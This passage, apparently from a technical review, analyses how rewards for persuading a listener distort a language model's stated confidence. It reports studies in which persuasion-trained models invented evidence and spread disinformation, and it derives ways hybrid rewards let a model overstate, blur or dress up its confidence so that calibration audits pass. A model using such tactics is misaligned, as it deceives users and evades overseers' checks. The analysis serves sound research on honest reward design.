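Other experiments reward influence explicitly. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a 3B Llama model with a reward equal to how far a simulated listener moved on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". In three-round conversations, the average movement rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also rose with two listeners not used in training, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 with one and from 0.80 to 0.87 with the other. The differences between listeners are far larger than the effect of training, so these figures may not predict how people would respond. Cheng and You take their framework from Bayesian persuasion, but their listener stays fixed and their reward has no term for truth, so nothing makes the speaker report honestly in the way the law makes the prosecutor do so.

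A written record of the facts makes it easier to check whether a model becomes less truthful as it becomes more persuasive. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. A Qwen3 model played the prosecutor for three rounds. Its reward was the rise in a simulated juror's belief in guilt, plus a small amount for correct formatting. A separate model then searched the transcripts for claims that the evidence didn't support.

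When the juror was told to start at 0.1, the 4B prosecutor raised the juror's belief by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after. The prosecutor also went from inventing about one claim per trial to more than six. Nearly every transcript contained at least one invented claim, compared with 73% for a model trained on a neutral juror, so a stubborn listener made the problem worse. The stubborn judge discussed earlier gave better results only because that prosecutor couldn't lie. The trained models also invented more claims when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which they hadn't been trained to do.

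The juror's average final belief of 0.96 also suggests that it made little allowance for the prosecutor's motive. If a Bayesian juror's starting belief of 0.1 matched the actual rate of guilt, its final beliefs would still average 0.1, because rises in some trials would be offset by falls in others. The comparison is loose because the 0.1 came from an instruction, not a measured rate of guilt, but the juror still ended up nearly certain in almost every trial.

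Some of the inventions may not have been lies. Wei and colleagues showed the prosecutor its own invented claims and asked whether the record supported them. Later checkpoints were worse at recognizing the same false claims, and all checkpoints did worse when asked during the trial than outside it. For a given checkpoint, the inventions themselves had become easier to spot. An influence reward may therefore damage the model's credence p as well as its report, and a model with an inaccurate p will mislead its listener even when it reports p honestly.

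Persuasion rewards are becoming more detailed. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measure a simulated listener's beliefs from its internal probabilities after every turn and reward the speaker for each change. The same measurements could be scored against the truth to provide a belief-accuracy reward. Cheng, Shen and colleagues trained small speakers on listeners with a range of biases and got 2.5% to 12% more belief change than with Bayesian listeners alone, even when the speakers then faced GPT-5-mini. Training with varied listeners kept speakers in the previous section's picture-describing game from using meaningless code, but when the reward is for influence, it makes them more persuasive with listeners in general.

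### What persuasion costs in accuracy

Simulated jurors and voters may reward things that people wouldn't. The largest test with people is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Almost 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about a political issue and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion. At each turn, it selected from at least 12 candidate replies the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The model writing the replies was not trained on these selections. Selection alone made the open Llama models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive, and the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 points.

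In another condition, they did train the speaker to imitate 9,270 successful conversations. This raised accuracy by 4.9 points and had no clear effect on persuasion, so training on persuasive material doesn't always make a model less truthful.

The study also found differences that can't be attributed to a persuasion reward. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its claims were 12.5 points less accurate, but OpenAI's training methods for both versions aren't public.

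People seem to have responded more to the number of claims than to their falsity. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but it became no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards treating inaccuracy as a by-product of making many factual claims, since a model that makes more of them gets more wrong. In the Old Bailey results, by contrast, invention was among the tactics most strongly associated with a rise in belief. The results may differ because an invented witness bears directly on a verdict, while an invented statistic is one of many in a political argument, or because the Old Bailey juror was a language model.

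The distinction matters less for reward design than it might seem, because a reward for influence doesn't penalize errors in either case. AI has also become more persuasive since 2025, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that it now surpasses human experts.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the kinds of action that companies and campaigns already count. They had two 8B models, Qwen and Llama, write product descriptions, election messages and social media posts, and trained them on whichever of two versions a simulated audience of 20 preferred. Harmful content increased after training in 18 of 20 comparisons. The headline figure, 189% more disinformation in social media posts, is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Llama's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

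The gains in influence were also modest. When people compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama models, they chose the trained model's description 56% of the time. Qwen's descriptions attracted barely more simulated customers after training, but misrepresentation in them rose from 0.9% to at least 1.3%.

### The case for rewarding good decisions

None of these experiments rewarded the speaker for how well the listener's choice turned out, as the decision reward at the start of this section does. Defenders of usefulness can fairly object that the evidence is about a different kind of reward. They would say that people want good decisions and that a probability is only a means to one. Readers often misunderstand percentages anyway, and in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment, overconfident advice led people to better answers.

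The theory partly supports them. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a plain recommendation can always replace a more detailed signal without changing the speaker's average payoff. If the model knows that the user with the plaque needs a probability of at least 0.6 to order, "order it" works as well as "62%".

They also show that full disclosure is optimal for the speaker if the speaker's payoff is a convex function of the listener's belief. The listener's own expected payoff is always convex, because each action's expected payoff is linear in the belief and the listener picks the action with the highest. In the plaque example, it is 0 up to a belief of 0.6 and then rises in a straight line. A speaker rewarded with the listener's payoff therefore gains nothing by blurring the evidence. The prosecutor can gain by blurring it because the number of convictions is a step function of the belief,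 which isn't convex.

This defence depends on when the developer measures the payoff. If the reward is the user's actual gain, honesty is the best policy even when the listener trusts every report. A model that persuades a trusting user to order at p = 0.3 loses 0.3 on average. If the reward is the user's own estimate at the time, the curve has the same convex shape, but the argument requires a listener who knows how the model reports its confidence and a model that has committed to a policy. With a trusting listener and training that scores one response at a time, this reward teaches the model to report a probability of 1.

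Whether a recommendation serves the user also depends on whose stakes the reward reflects. Suppose the developer assumes a threshold of 0.6, but a wrong plaque would embarrass this user so much that the right threshold is 0.8. At p = 0.7 the model says "order it", and the user loses 0.1 on average. An honest "70%" would have let the user decline. A recommendation is safest when the user has told the model what is at stake, or when the stakes hardly vary. A number is more useful when other people will read the answer and make their own decisions.

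Finally, rewarding usefulness requires a payoff that the developer can measure. Someone eventually notices a wrong date on a plaque, and a shop can wait for returns and complaints before it counts a sale as a success. With a vote or a political opinion, often nothing that happens later shows whether the choice was good for the person who made it. The developer can then reward only the choice itself or how satisfied the person feels about it.

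## Rewards that combine a scoring rule with a listener term

A developer whose only measure of the listener's reaction is sales or satisfaction often still knows which of the model's answers were right. An obvious compromise is a *hybrid reward*, which adds a score for the stated confidence to a term for the listener's reaction. The score is meant to keep the stated confidence honest, and the listener term is meant to keep the message useful. Whether this works depends on what the listener term rewards and which part of the message it can influence.

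### A bonus for being believed

Take the Brier reward and add λ times the listener's belief, where λ sets the size of the bonus. A face-value listener has b = r, so the expected reward is

−(r − p)² − p(1 − p) + λr

Its slope in r is −2(r − p) + λ, which is zero at

r = p + λ/2

For the bridge answer, with p = 0.7 and λ = 0.2, the best report is 0.8. The extra 0.1 raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.01 and the bonus by 0.02. A smaller bonus leads to a smaller overstatement, but any positive bonus still makes some overstatement optimal, because the expected Brier penalty is almost flat near the honest report. With λ = 0.2, the model also reports 1 for every credence of 0.9 or more, because the scale ends at 1.

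The size of the overstatement depends on the scoring rule. It equals λ divided by the weight the rule puts on bets with thresholds near the report, r. For the full Brier score, that weight is 2 everywhere. For the log score, it is 1/(r(1 − r)), so the overstatement approaches zero as the report nears 0 or 1. With the same λ, the best report under the log score for p = 0.7 is about 0.74, and no credence below 1 leads to a report of 1.

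A bonus for an action distorts the reports in another way. Suppose the listener acts when the model's report reaches a threshold t, and the model then gets a bonus of λ. A model whose credence p is above t gets the bonus by reporting honestly. If p is below t, the model can get the bonus with the smallest Brier penalty by reporting exactly t, which worsens its expected score by (t − p)². This gives it a higher expected reward than honesty whenever t − p is less than √λ.

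The user with the plaque orders if the model reports a confidence of at least 0.6. If the bonus λ is 0.04, the model reports 0.6 for every credence from 0.4 to 0.6. The width of this range is proportional to the square root of λ, so cutting the bonus to a quarter of its size only halves the range.

| Bonus λ | Credences reported as 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| 0.0025 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
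| 0.0001 | 0.59 to 0.60 |

So even a bonus of one hundredth of the Brier score's full range affects a band ten percentage points wide. The band lies just below the user's threshold, where an overstatement changes the decision. At a credence of 0.5, an overstatement leads the user to order the plaque and lose 0.1 on average.

### What a Bayesian listener can undo

A listener who knows that the model adds 0.1 can subtract it. This doesn't stop the model from adding it, because raising the report still raises the listener's belief by the same amount. If the model reported an honest 0.7, this listener would believe 0.6. So the reports stay inflated, the beliefs are accurate, and the model loses 0.01 of Brier score per answer without gaining any influence.

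At the top of the scale, the listener can't recover the model's credence from its report. A report of 1 could come from a credence of 0.9 or 0.99, so a Bayesian listener believes the average of the credences that lead to that report. This makes the problem worse, because a model with a somewhat lower credence now gains by reporting 1 too. If credences are spread evenly and λ is 0.2, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 1 for every credence above about 0.84, and the listener's belief is then about 0.92. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* proves a more general result: speakers exaggerate, and some of them share the highest messages, however large the penalty for lying.

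With the action bonus, the listener can avoid being fooled on average but can't recover the lost information. A report of 0.6 now means a credence between 0.4 and 0.6, averaging 0.5, so the listener stops ordering at 0.6 and waits for a higher number. With evenly spread credences and λ = 0.04, one stable outcome is for the listener to require a report of 0.7. The model then reports 0.7 for every credence from 0.5 to 0.7. These credences average 0.6, so the listener gains nothing on average from ordering on those reports, and can't tell a bad bet at 0.51 from a good one at 0.69. This is the same kind of information loss as in the prosecutor example, and it happens even though the reward includes a strictly proper scoring rule.

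These corrections require a listener who knows how the model exaggerates, and users may know little about that. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found high trust even among people who had never used the assistant. Their reliance fell to roughly chance level only when they were very confident in their own answer and got feedback that the assistant was consistently unhelpful. For most users, the calculation that assumes listeners take reports at face value is probably the safer guide to a bonus's effect.

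Replacing the bonus with a belief-accuracy term removes the reward for persuasion but leaves a conflict between making the report accurate and making the listener's belief accurate. If the two are weighted equally and the listener is the sceptic from earlier, the best report is about 0.735, the same as for an audience in which half the listeners are sceptics and half take reports at face value.

### Penalizing only miscalibration

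Another design keeps the influence reward and punishes the model only when its stated probabilities don't match how often it is right. Outsiders can check this without knowing how the model works. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, ran such a check on the property website Redfin, which labels a home "hot" if it has at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Only 53.1% of the 2,150 hot homes they followed had an accepted offer in that time.

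In one theoretical model, a platform wants a customer to buy a product and sends them a forecast about it, but the customer never sees the algorithm behind the forecast. The platform incurs a penalty proportional to the average distance between its forecasts and the true frequencies. With no penalty, the forecast is cheap talk, and a customer who wouldn't have bought without it ignores it. With a high enough penalty, the platform can get the full Bayesian persuasion payoff, as if it had publicly committed to a forecasting policy.

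In the courtroom example, the prosecutor does best with an investigation that labels 60 of 100 defendants as 50% likely to be guilty, and 30 of those 60 are guilty. The label is perfectly calibrated, so the penalty is zero. If the prosecutor secretly adds one more innocent defendant to the group, a 50% guilt rate would require 30.5 guilty people out of 61, but only 30 are guilty, so the total calibration error rises by half a case. The move also wins one more conviction. A penalty of 2 per case of error cancels that gain, which is enough to deter the move. The judge can therefore rely on the label and convict all 60 defendants, including the 30 who are innocent.

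With a penalty of only 1, the prosecutor would cheat if the judge always convicted. To prevent this, the judge would have to limit convictions to half of the 60, so the prosecutor would get only 30. A stronger penalty makes the prosecutor more credible, and the prosecutor uses this credibility to persuade the judge. Guo and Shmaya prove that in games of this kind, for a natural family of distance measures, the sender's best payoff never falls as the penalty rises.

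They also find that a sender facing a weak penalty does better with more extreme claims, because cheating on one creates a larger discrepancy. Their example is Airbnb's "superhost" label, which requires hosts to cancel less than 1% of bookings. A guest who suffers a cancellation and hears of another recent one has good reason to doubt the label.

If the prosecutor can say only "guilty" or "innocent" and is penalized for each false statement, the only way to avoid the penalty is to tell the truth about each defendant. But a prosecutor who can report probabilities can say "50%" for every defendant, which can be accurate for the group without revealing who is guilty.

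Penalizing the belief instead of the statement doesn't solve this. Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, penalize a sender for producing a belief different from the one its usual policy would have produced. In their example, the chance that the receiver should act is one-third, the receiver acts if it believes that chance is at least one-half, and the sender always wants the receiver to act.

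| Penalty for distorting belief | How often the receiver acts | What the sender reveals |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Nothing |
| Equal to the distortion | 1/3 of the time | Everything |
| Prohibitive | 2/3 of the time | A blurred signal |

A larger penalty for deception can leave the receiver worse informed. Under the moderate penalty, the sender would cheat on a vague message, so only a fully revealing one is credible, and the receiver is perfectly informed. Under the prohibitive penalty, the receiver can trust vague messages too, and half of the receiver's actions are mistakes.

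### Two forecasts that both pass

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) reaches a similar result for a listener who checks an expert's record over time. The listener has no theory of how the expert behaves. If past forecasts match past frequencies closely enough, the listener accepts the next forecast as stated. Otherwise, the expert receives a penalty.

Their example is a place where tomorrow's weather is the same as today's with probability 0.8. An expert who knows this should forecast an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. The expert can also blur these forecasts. After a wet day, the expert says 60% two times out of three and 40% otherwise, and after a dry day does the reverse. On days with a 60% forecast, it then rains

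2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6

of the time, so these forecasts are calibrated as well. Jain and Perchet compare three sets of forecasts over ten days, five of them rainy, and the Brier scores below follow from their data.

| Forecasts | Calibration test | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, 80% or 20% | Pass | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Blurred, 60% or 40% | Pass | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
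| Extreme, 100% or 0% | Fail | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The blurred forecasts pass the test and the extreme ones fail, even though the extreme ones have the better Brier score. The extreme forecasts also separate wet days from dry ones as well as the truthful forecasts do. Someone who knew about the exaggeration could easily correct it, but nobody can recover the truthful forecasts from the blurred ones.

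Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, a calibrated expert can use any set of forecasts that comes from averaging truthful ones in this way, and no other set. Forecasts can therefore be vaguer than the truth but not more extreme. If the penalty for failing the test is large enough, the expert's best payoff is again the full persuasion payoff, even though the expert never commits to a policy.

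They apply this to a financial platform whose users spend more time on the site when its forecasts leave them uncertain. Precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation, so it has to balance reputation against time on the site. With suitable weights, its best policy is to announce 15% and 85% when the true probabilities are 5% and 95%. These announcements are perfectly calibrated, but their expected Brier score is 0.1275, compared with 0.0475 for announcing the true probabilities. Rewarding a chatbot for keeping conversations going might similarly give it an incentive to understate its confidence.

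Real tests tolerate some calibration error, which gives the expert more freedom to influence the listener. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) derives the best policy for a self-interested forecaster who is allowed a fixed amount of calibration error and whose listener takes each forecast at face value. When the forecaster's payoff depends only on what the listener does, the best forecasts are too high at the top of the scale, too low at the bottom, and calibrated in between.

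For the prosecutor, only the overstatement matters. If a share x of defendants receive a forecast of 0.5 and the group includes everyone who is guilty, the ECE is 0.5x − 0.3. An allowance of 0.03, the ECE that RLCR reached on HotpotQA, permits 66 convictions instead of 60, and an allowance of 0.2 lets the prosecutor convict everyone. So a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a model isn't shaping its reports to influence people.

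Feng and Tang note, however, that a larger allowance sometimes leaves the listener better off, because a forecaster with more freedom to exaggerate may switch to a policy that happens to reveal more. A developer can't count on this, since it depends on both parties' payoffs.

### Charging for lost resolution

A proper scoring rule penalizes blurring because vague forecasts lose resolution. To see how much weight the rule needs, we can reward the prosecutor, who knows who is guilty, with 1 for each conviction minus w times the Brier score.

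Start with calibrated policies only. Full disclosure convicts the 30 guilty defendants and has a Brier score of zero, so the average reward is 0.3. The blurred policy convicts 60, each with a forecast of 0.5 and so a Brier penalty of 0.25. Its average reward is

0.6 × (1 − 0.25w) = 0.6 − 0.15w

Full disclosure is better when 0.3 > 0.6 − 0.15w, which means w > 2. It then also beats every other calibrated policy. When a group's guilt rate b is high enough for the judge to convict, keeping the group together earns 1 − wb(1 − b) per person, while separating the guilty from the innocent earns b. Separation wins whenever w > 1/b, and 1/b is at most 2 because b is at least 0.5.

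If the judge takes every report at face value, the prosecutor no longer has to be calibrated. Reporting 0.5 for an innocent defendant secures a conviction, which is worth 1, but incurs a penalty of 0.25w. An honest report of 0 gives a reward of 0, so honesty is better only if w is above 4. At w = 3, the best policy is to report 1 for the guilty and 0.5 for the innocent, so that the judge convicts everyone. The average reward is then 0.475, compared with 0.3 for full disclosure.

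Both thresholds assume the prosecutor is certain about each case. If the prosecutor's credence is 0.4, moving the report to 0.5 lowers the expected score by only 0.01w, so w would have to be above 100 to prevent it. This is the earlier action bonus with λ = 1/w. The problem remains even if the prosecutor is restricted to calibrated policies. With evenly spread credences and w = 50, the calibrated policy with the highest expected reward still reports 0.5 for every credence from 0.4 to 0.6.

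When a model's reward depends on the listener's action, no finite weight on the scoring rule makes the model completely honest near the listener's threshold for acting. A heavier weight does narrow the range of credences the model misreports, whereas a heavier calibration penalty doesn't narrow the range it blurs.

### Giving the number and the prose separate jobs

In all of these hybrids, the scoring rule and the listener term apply to the same report. A model's answer usually contains a stated number and several sentences of prose, so a developer could instead reward the two separately. A scoring rule would compare the number with the truth. A listener would read the prose with the number hidden and guess the number, and the reward for the prose would depend on how close the guess was.

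Let c be the listener's guess, y the outcome (1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong) and μ the weight on the prose. The reward is

−(r − y)² − μ(c − r)²

and its expected value is

−(r − p)² − p(1 − p) − μ(c − r)²

Both squared terms that depend on the model's choices are zero when r = p and c = p. The model therefore does best, for any μ, by reporting an honest number and writing prose that conveys the same confidence, provided that some wording leads the listener to guess p. As with the Brier score alone, the developer must also reward correct answers.

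Here the listener estimates the probability the model meant to convey, whereas a belief-accuracy reward scores the listener's own belief. A sceptic who hears 0.7 and believes 0.62 can still recognize that the model meant 0.7, so the model gains nothing by overstating its confidence to people who distrust chatbots or have evidence of their own. However, the reward doesn't ensure accurate beliefs, since a listener may understand the model perfectly and still give its report too little weight.

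The two parts can still interfere if the prose can't express the number. Suppose no wording brings the listener's guess above 0.8 and the model's credence is 0.9. With μ = 1, the model maximizes its reward by reporting 0.85, because moving the number towards the guess reduces the total penalty. The developer can prevent this by fixing the number before scoring the prose, and by letting the scoring rule train only the number and the listener term train only the prose.

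These results are derivations, and no published experiment seems to have trained a model on the full combination. However, some evidence suggests that the two parts need to be treated separately. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the confidence a model expresses in language and its internal confidence as separate channels. Changing the tone of a prompt could raise the expressed confidence without bringing it closer to the internal probabilities, so training only one channel may leave the other wrong.

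A listener can also infer much about a model's confidence from reasoning that wasn't trained to convey it. In *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), GPT-4o-mini read a DeepSeek model's reasoning and tried to predict its answer and confidence. Given 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the reader's uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84, almost the same as the 0.85 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.57, so the reader could often identify doubtful answers without recovering DeepSeek's exact confidence.

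### Numbers first, words afterwards

The closest published method trains a model to state its confidence as a number, then has another model put that number into words. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aim to make stated confidence match how consistently a model gives the same answer. During training, the model writes 32 responses to a trivia question, with a confidence for every sentence. For each sentence, a judge finds the share of the other responses that agree with it. This share serves as the model's credence, which I call g.

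The reward is a weighted sum. Closeness between the stated number and g has a weight of 12, the Brier score against the truth has a weight of 1, and correctness has a weight of 1. Two checks on the format of the output have a weight of 3 each. For a one-sentence answer that is right with probability p, the two terms that depend on r are

−12(r − g)² − (r − y)²

and the best report is (12g + p)/13. Suppose the model gives "1931" in 90% of its responses but is right in only 60% of such cases. The best report is then about 0.88, so this reward mainly teaches the model to describe its own consistency. Reversing the two weights would lead to a report of about 0.62. The choice of weights here amounts to a choice about what honesty means when a model is consistently wrong.

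Liu and colleagues also ask the model to judge how faithful its own numbers are. Responses with above-average faithfulness count for more in training if the model judged their faithfulness accurately. The training omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which raised average faithfulness from 0.72 to 0.78 in a preliminary test.

After training, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite rewrites each response, replacing the numbers with hedges from a table that links phrases to levels of confidence. The measure in the next table averages how close the expressed confidence is to g. A perfect match scores 1, and expressions unrelated to g score about 0.5.

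| Model | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Full method, numbers | Full method, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

These scores are averages over ten datasets, only one of which the models had trained on. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini-3.1-Pro 0.70 when prompted to hedge carefully. The rewritten text also scored well above the 0.66 and 0.67 that the same small models reached with the fine-tuning method from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. That method also starts from a fixed table of hedges.

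The smaller terms in the reward mattered too. In an early version of the Llama experiment, removing the term that rewarded correct answers reduced accuracy on the training task from 39% to 27%. Removing the Brier term worsened the Brier score from 0.51 to 0.56.

One weakness of the results for words is that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite both wrote the hedged text and judged how confident it sounded, so the writer and the reader may share habits that people don't. Liu and colleagues did confirm that the judge's ratings generally agree with people's. Their human evaluators also preferred the rewritten text to the older method's in at least 95% of comparisons, but they were judging qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. The comparisons didn't test how accurately the evaluators could recover the number from the text.

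This method doesn't use a listener reward to shape the prose. This limits how well the wording can suit its readers, but it also means that training can't teach the rewriter to exploit a listener. The wording can also be no better than the confidence number it expresses. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their own method of rewriting finished answers.

### A listener who reads the reasoning

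One hybrid reward used in training rewards prose for its effect on a listener. In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B vision-language model to write out its reasoning and then predict which of two generated pictures people preferred. They noticed that its choices were less accurate when a second model read the same reasoning and disagreed with its assessment.

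They therefore let a frozen copy of the original model act as the listener. It sees the pictures and the reasoning but not the final choice, and gives a probability to the correct picture. The reward is

format + 0.5 × correctness + 0.5 × max(0, listener's probability − 0.5)

where format and correctness are each 0 or 1. The listener can thus add at most 0.25, half as much as a correct choice.

| Measure | Without listener | With listener |
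|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ImageReward test | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| Accuracy on newer images | 72% | 76% |
| Same images, reasoning replaced by a fixed sentence | 73% | 70% |
| Reasoning contradicts the choice | 10.1% | 8.3% |

The accuracy figures for newer images have a margin of error of 1.2 points. The gain there is more convincing than the tiny one on ImageReward, a test that uses pictures from older image generators. The third row shows that removing the reasoning didn't hurt the ordinary model, while the listener-trained model lost six points, so its choices seem to depend more on what it writes. That is an improvement for a user who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust an answer.

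The listener term is tied to the truth, which makes it much safer than a reward for persuasion alone. But it isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.7 that people preferred the left-hand picture. If its reasoning brings the listener to a probability b above 0.5 for that picture, the listener term earns

0.5 × 0.7 × (b − 0.5)

on average, and nothing in the other 30% of cases, however misled the listener was. At b = 0.7 this is 0.07, and at b = 1 it is 0.175. The best reasoning therefore makes the listener certain. Gambashidze and colleagues describe the listener's score as calibrated, but this reward gives the model no reason to keep it so. Using the Brier score of the listener's probability instead would make 0.7 the best target.

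LACIE doesn't require the listener to hold a particular degree of belief either. Damani and colleagues' RLCR applies a proper scoring rule to the stated number but doesn't score the prose, so it could supply half of the split reward.

A more recent hybrid reward represents the listener by a tolerance for mistakes. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with the usual rewards for correctness, format and Brier score, and adds rewards for coverage at several levels of risk. Coverage at 5% risk is the share of questions for which a user could accept the answers while keeping the error rate within 5%. Two further terms encourage diverse confidence values. Removing the Brier term made little difference to the results and sometimes improved them.

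That finding is useful for someone who only needs to decide which answers to accept, but the Brier term may still be needed when people read the numbers. If coverage depends only on how answers rank by confidence, a model could halve every stated probability and keep the same coverage. A listener who takes the numbers at face value would then assign a probability of 0.35 to an answer for which the model's credence was 0.7.

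### An honest number beside misleading prose

With the split reward, the model can still exploit a simulated listener's quirks through its wording. Suppose the simulated listener associates "as local records show" with a confidence of 0.7, while people take the phrase as near proof. The model can state 0.7 and add this phrase to the answer about the bridge. If 0.7 is the model's actual confidence, both parts of the reward are at their maximum, because the report is honest and the listener recovers the number exactly. A person who pays more attention to the sentence than to the number may end up with a confidence of 0.95.

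An auditor who checks only the stated numbers would find nothing wrong. The honestly reported number could even make matters worse by giving the user a reason to trust the rest of the message.

Training with a population of listeners, as in the picture-describing game, would help and would also change which words are best. For a stated number r, the average squared error of the listeners' guesses is

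(average guess − r)² + variance of the guesses

so the reward favours words that people interpret alike. For r = 0.7, a phrase with an average reading of exactly 0.7 but as wide a spread as "likely" loses about 0.017. A phrase that listeners read as 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.05, loses only 0.005, so the model should choose it although its average meaning is slightly off.

A single averaged listener would hide this difference. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses the average of people's ratings as the true meaning of hedged text, but acknowledges that the average is a poor fit because people's perceptions vary so much. It suggests modelling the whole distribution of readings instead.

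The clearest wording would repeat the number, as in "there's about a 70% chance that this is right". Every listener would recover 0.7, so the reward would not influence the rest of the prose, however authoritative it sounded. The developer could prevent this by removing percentages from the text before the listener reads it, so that the listener has to guess from the words and tone. But the reward would then depend more on how the simulated listener interprets tone, which is where it is most likely to differ from people.
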